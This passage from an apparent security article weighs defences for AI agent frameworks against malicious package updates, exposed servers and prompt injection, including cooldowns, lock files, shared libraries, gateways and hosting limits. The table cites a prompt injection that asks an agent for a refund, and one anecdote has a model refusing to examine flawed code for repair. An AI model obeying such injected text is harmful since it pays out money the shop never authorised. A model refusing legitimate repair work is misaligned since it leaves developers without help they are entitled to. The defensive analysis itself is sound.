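A three-day cooldown would have avoided all three malicious packages, but it would also have left a Langflow server vulnerable for more than two days after the attacks began. PyPI advises combining a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner so that security fixes don't have to wait. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt security updates from cooldowns by default.

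This exemption is a sensible compromise, but it works only if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix. An attacker would have to get a false advisory published to exploit it, which is harder than uploading a package. The bigger problem is that the tools will treat a real fix with no advisory yet as an ordinary update and hold it back.

Cooldowns depend partly on other people installing the malware first and reporting it. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first after an hour and 19 minutes. But security companies also scan new packages, and Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* claims that the company detected both Agent Framework releases within three minutes. If scanners can do that reliably, a cooldown of a day or so would give most of the protection.

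Lock files record the exact version of each package and a checksum of its contents, so an application doesn't pick up a new release until a developer chooses to install it. If the developer never updates the file, the application won't get any fixes released later.

Microsoft's advice after the attack has the same drawback. Taylor tells unaffected developers to stay on version 1.26.0 until Microsoft gives further guidance. Microsoft also closed the framework's GitHub repository as a precaution and, in late November, had no date for reopening it. The closure is reasonable while the cause is unknown, but it prevents developers from following or contributing repairs in the usual way.

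### One shared library or many private copies

These attacks are a reason not to have so many applications depend on one package. The alternative is for each developer to write the same code, and most have less time and expertise than LangChain's maintainers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 developers each write their own loader for saved objects, and each has a 20% chance of leaving a serious flaw in it. About 200 applications will be vulnerable, in different ways. If they all use a shared loader with a 5% chance of such a flaw, the expected number falls to 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A shared library can therefore be safer on average and still leave far more applications vulnerable at once when it has a flaw.

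An attacker who finds the flaw in the shared loader can also reuse the same attack against every application that uses it, which gives attackers more reason to look for one. But sharing the loader also helps defenders, because security researchers examine popular packages and one release repairs every application that installs it. Nobody is likely to review the 200 private loaders, and each would need its own repair.

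The shared library seems the better choice for code that is hard to get right, such as loaders, sandbox connections and login systems. Enforcing a maximum refund takes three lines of code, so the shop gains little by depending on an outside package for it.

Developers can also install only the parts of a framework they need. In Agent Framework, only the meta-package, which exists mainly to install the other packages, carried the malware, so developers who had installed just individual packages didn't receive it. How maintainers divide their code affects how easy this is. LangChain made it harder by putting the Pandas agent in the same package as PALChain.

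### What models, gateways and hosting platforms can do

An application doesn't have to rely on its framework for every protection. The model may refuse a harmful request, a gateway can check the traffic between the application and the model, and the hosting platform can limit what the whole program can reach. How much each one helps depends on the problem:

| Problem | Model | Gateway | Hosting platform |
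|---|---|---|---|
| A polite prompt injection asks for a refund | May ignore it | Can check the text and the tool call that the model requests | Sees an ordinary request to the payment system |
| A stranger runs code on a Langflow server without logging in | No help | No help | Can keep strangers out and limit the damage |
| A malicious update steals access keys | No help | No help | Can block unknown destinations and restrict what the keys open |

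Models are the least dependable of the three for a framework to build on, because developers can switch models at any time. Madhavapeddy describes trying to repair flawed software. Claude Fable refused to examine the code because of its security restrictions, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did the work. An attacker could have made the same switch just as easily.

A gateway keeps its checks in place when the model or framework changes. One administrator can switch on a check for every application that uses the gateway. But the gateway misses shell commands and anything else that doesn't pass through it, and it is one more widely used package that can fail, as LiteLLM did.

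Hosting platforms offer the best protection against the flaws that attackers have exploited most. Strangers could not have reached a Langflow server behind a company's own login page, whatever Langflow's default. Blocking connections to unknown websites would have stopped the Agent Framework malware from sending anything. Hosting also has weak points. Azure can issue access tokens to programs running on its machines so developers don't have to store passwords, and the malware was written to request those tokens for 12 kinds of service. Tokens with narrow permissions would have been much less useful to the attacker.

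Safety layers combine well when they catch different cases. If a framework's feature stops 17% of harmful cases and a gateway stops half of the remainder, together they stop about 58%. If both send the text to the same moderation service, the second check stops almost no additional cases. No one seems to have measured how much these layers overlap in real applications.

Outside layers can therefore replace much of what frameworks do about logins, network access and stolen keys. They are less suited to checking whether a particular action makes sense. Approval works well in the framework because the tool call, its inputs and the conversation are all available there just before the action runs. For refunds, the shop does have one good alternative, since its payment system could reject any refund larger than the original order, whichever framework, model or gateway the request came through.
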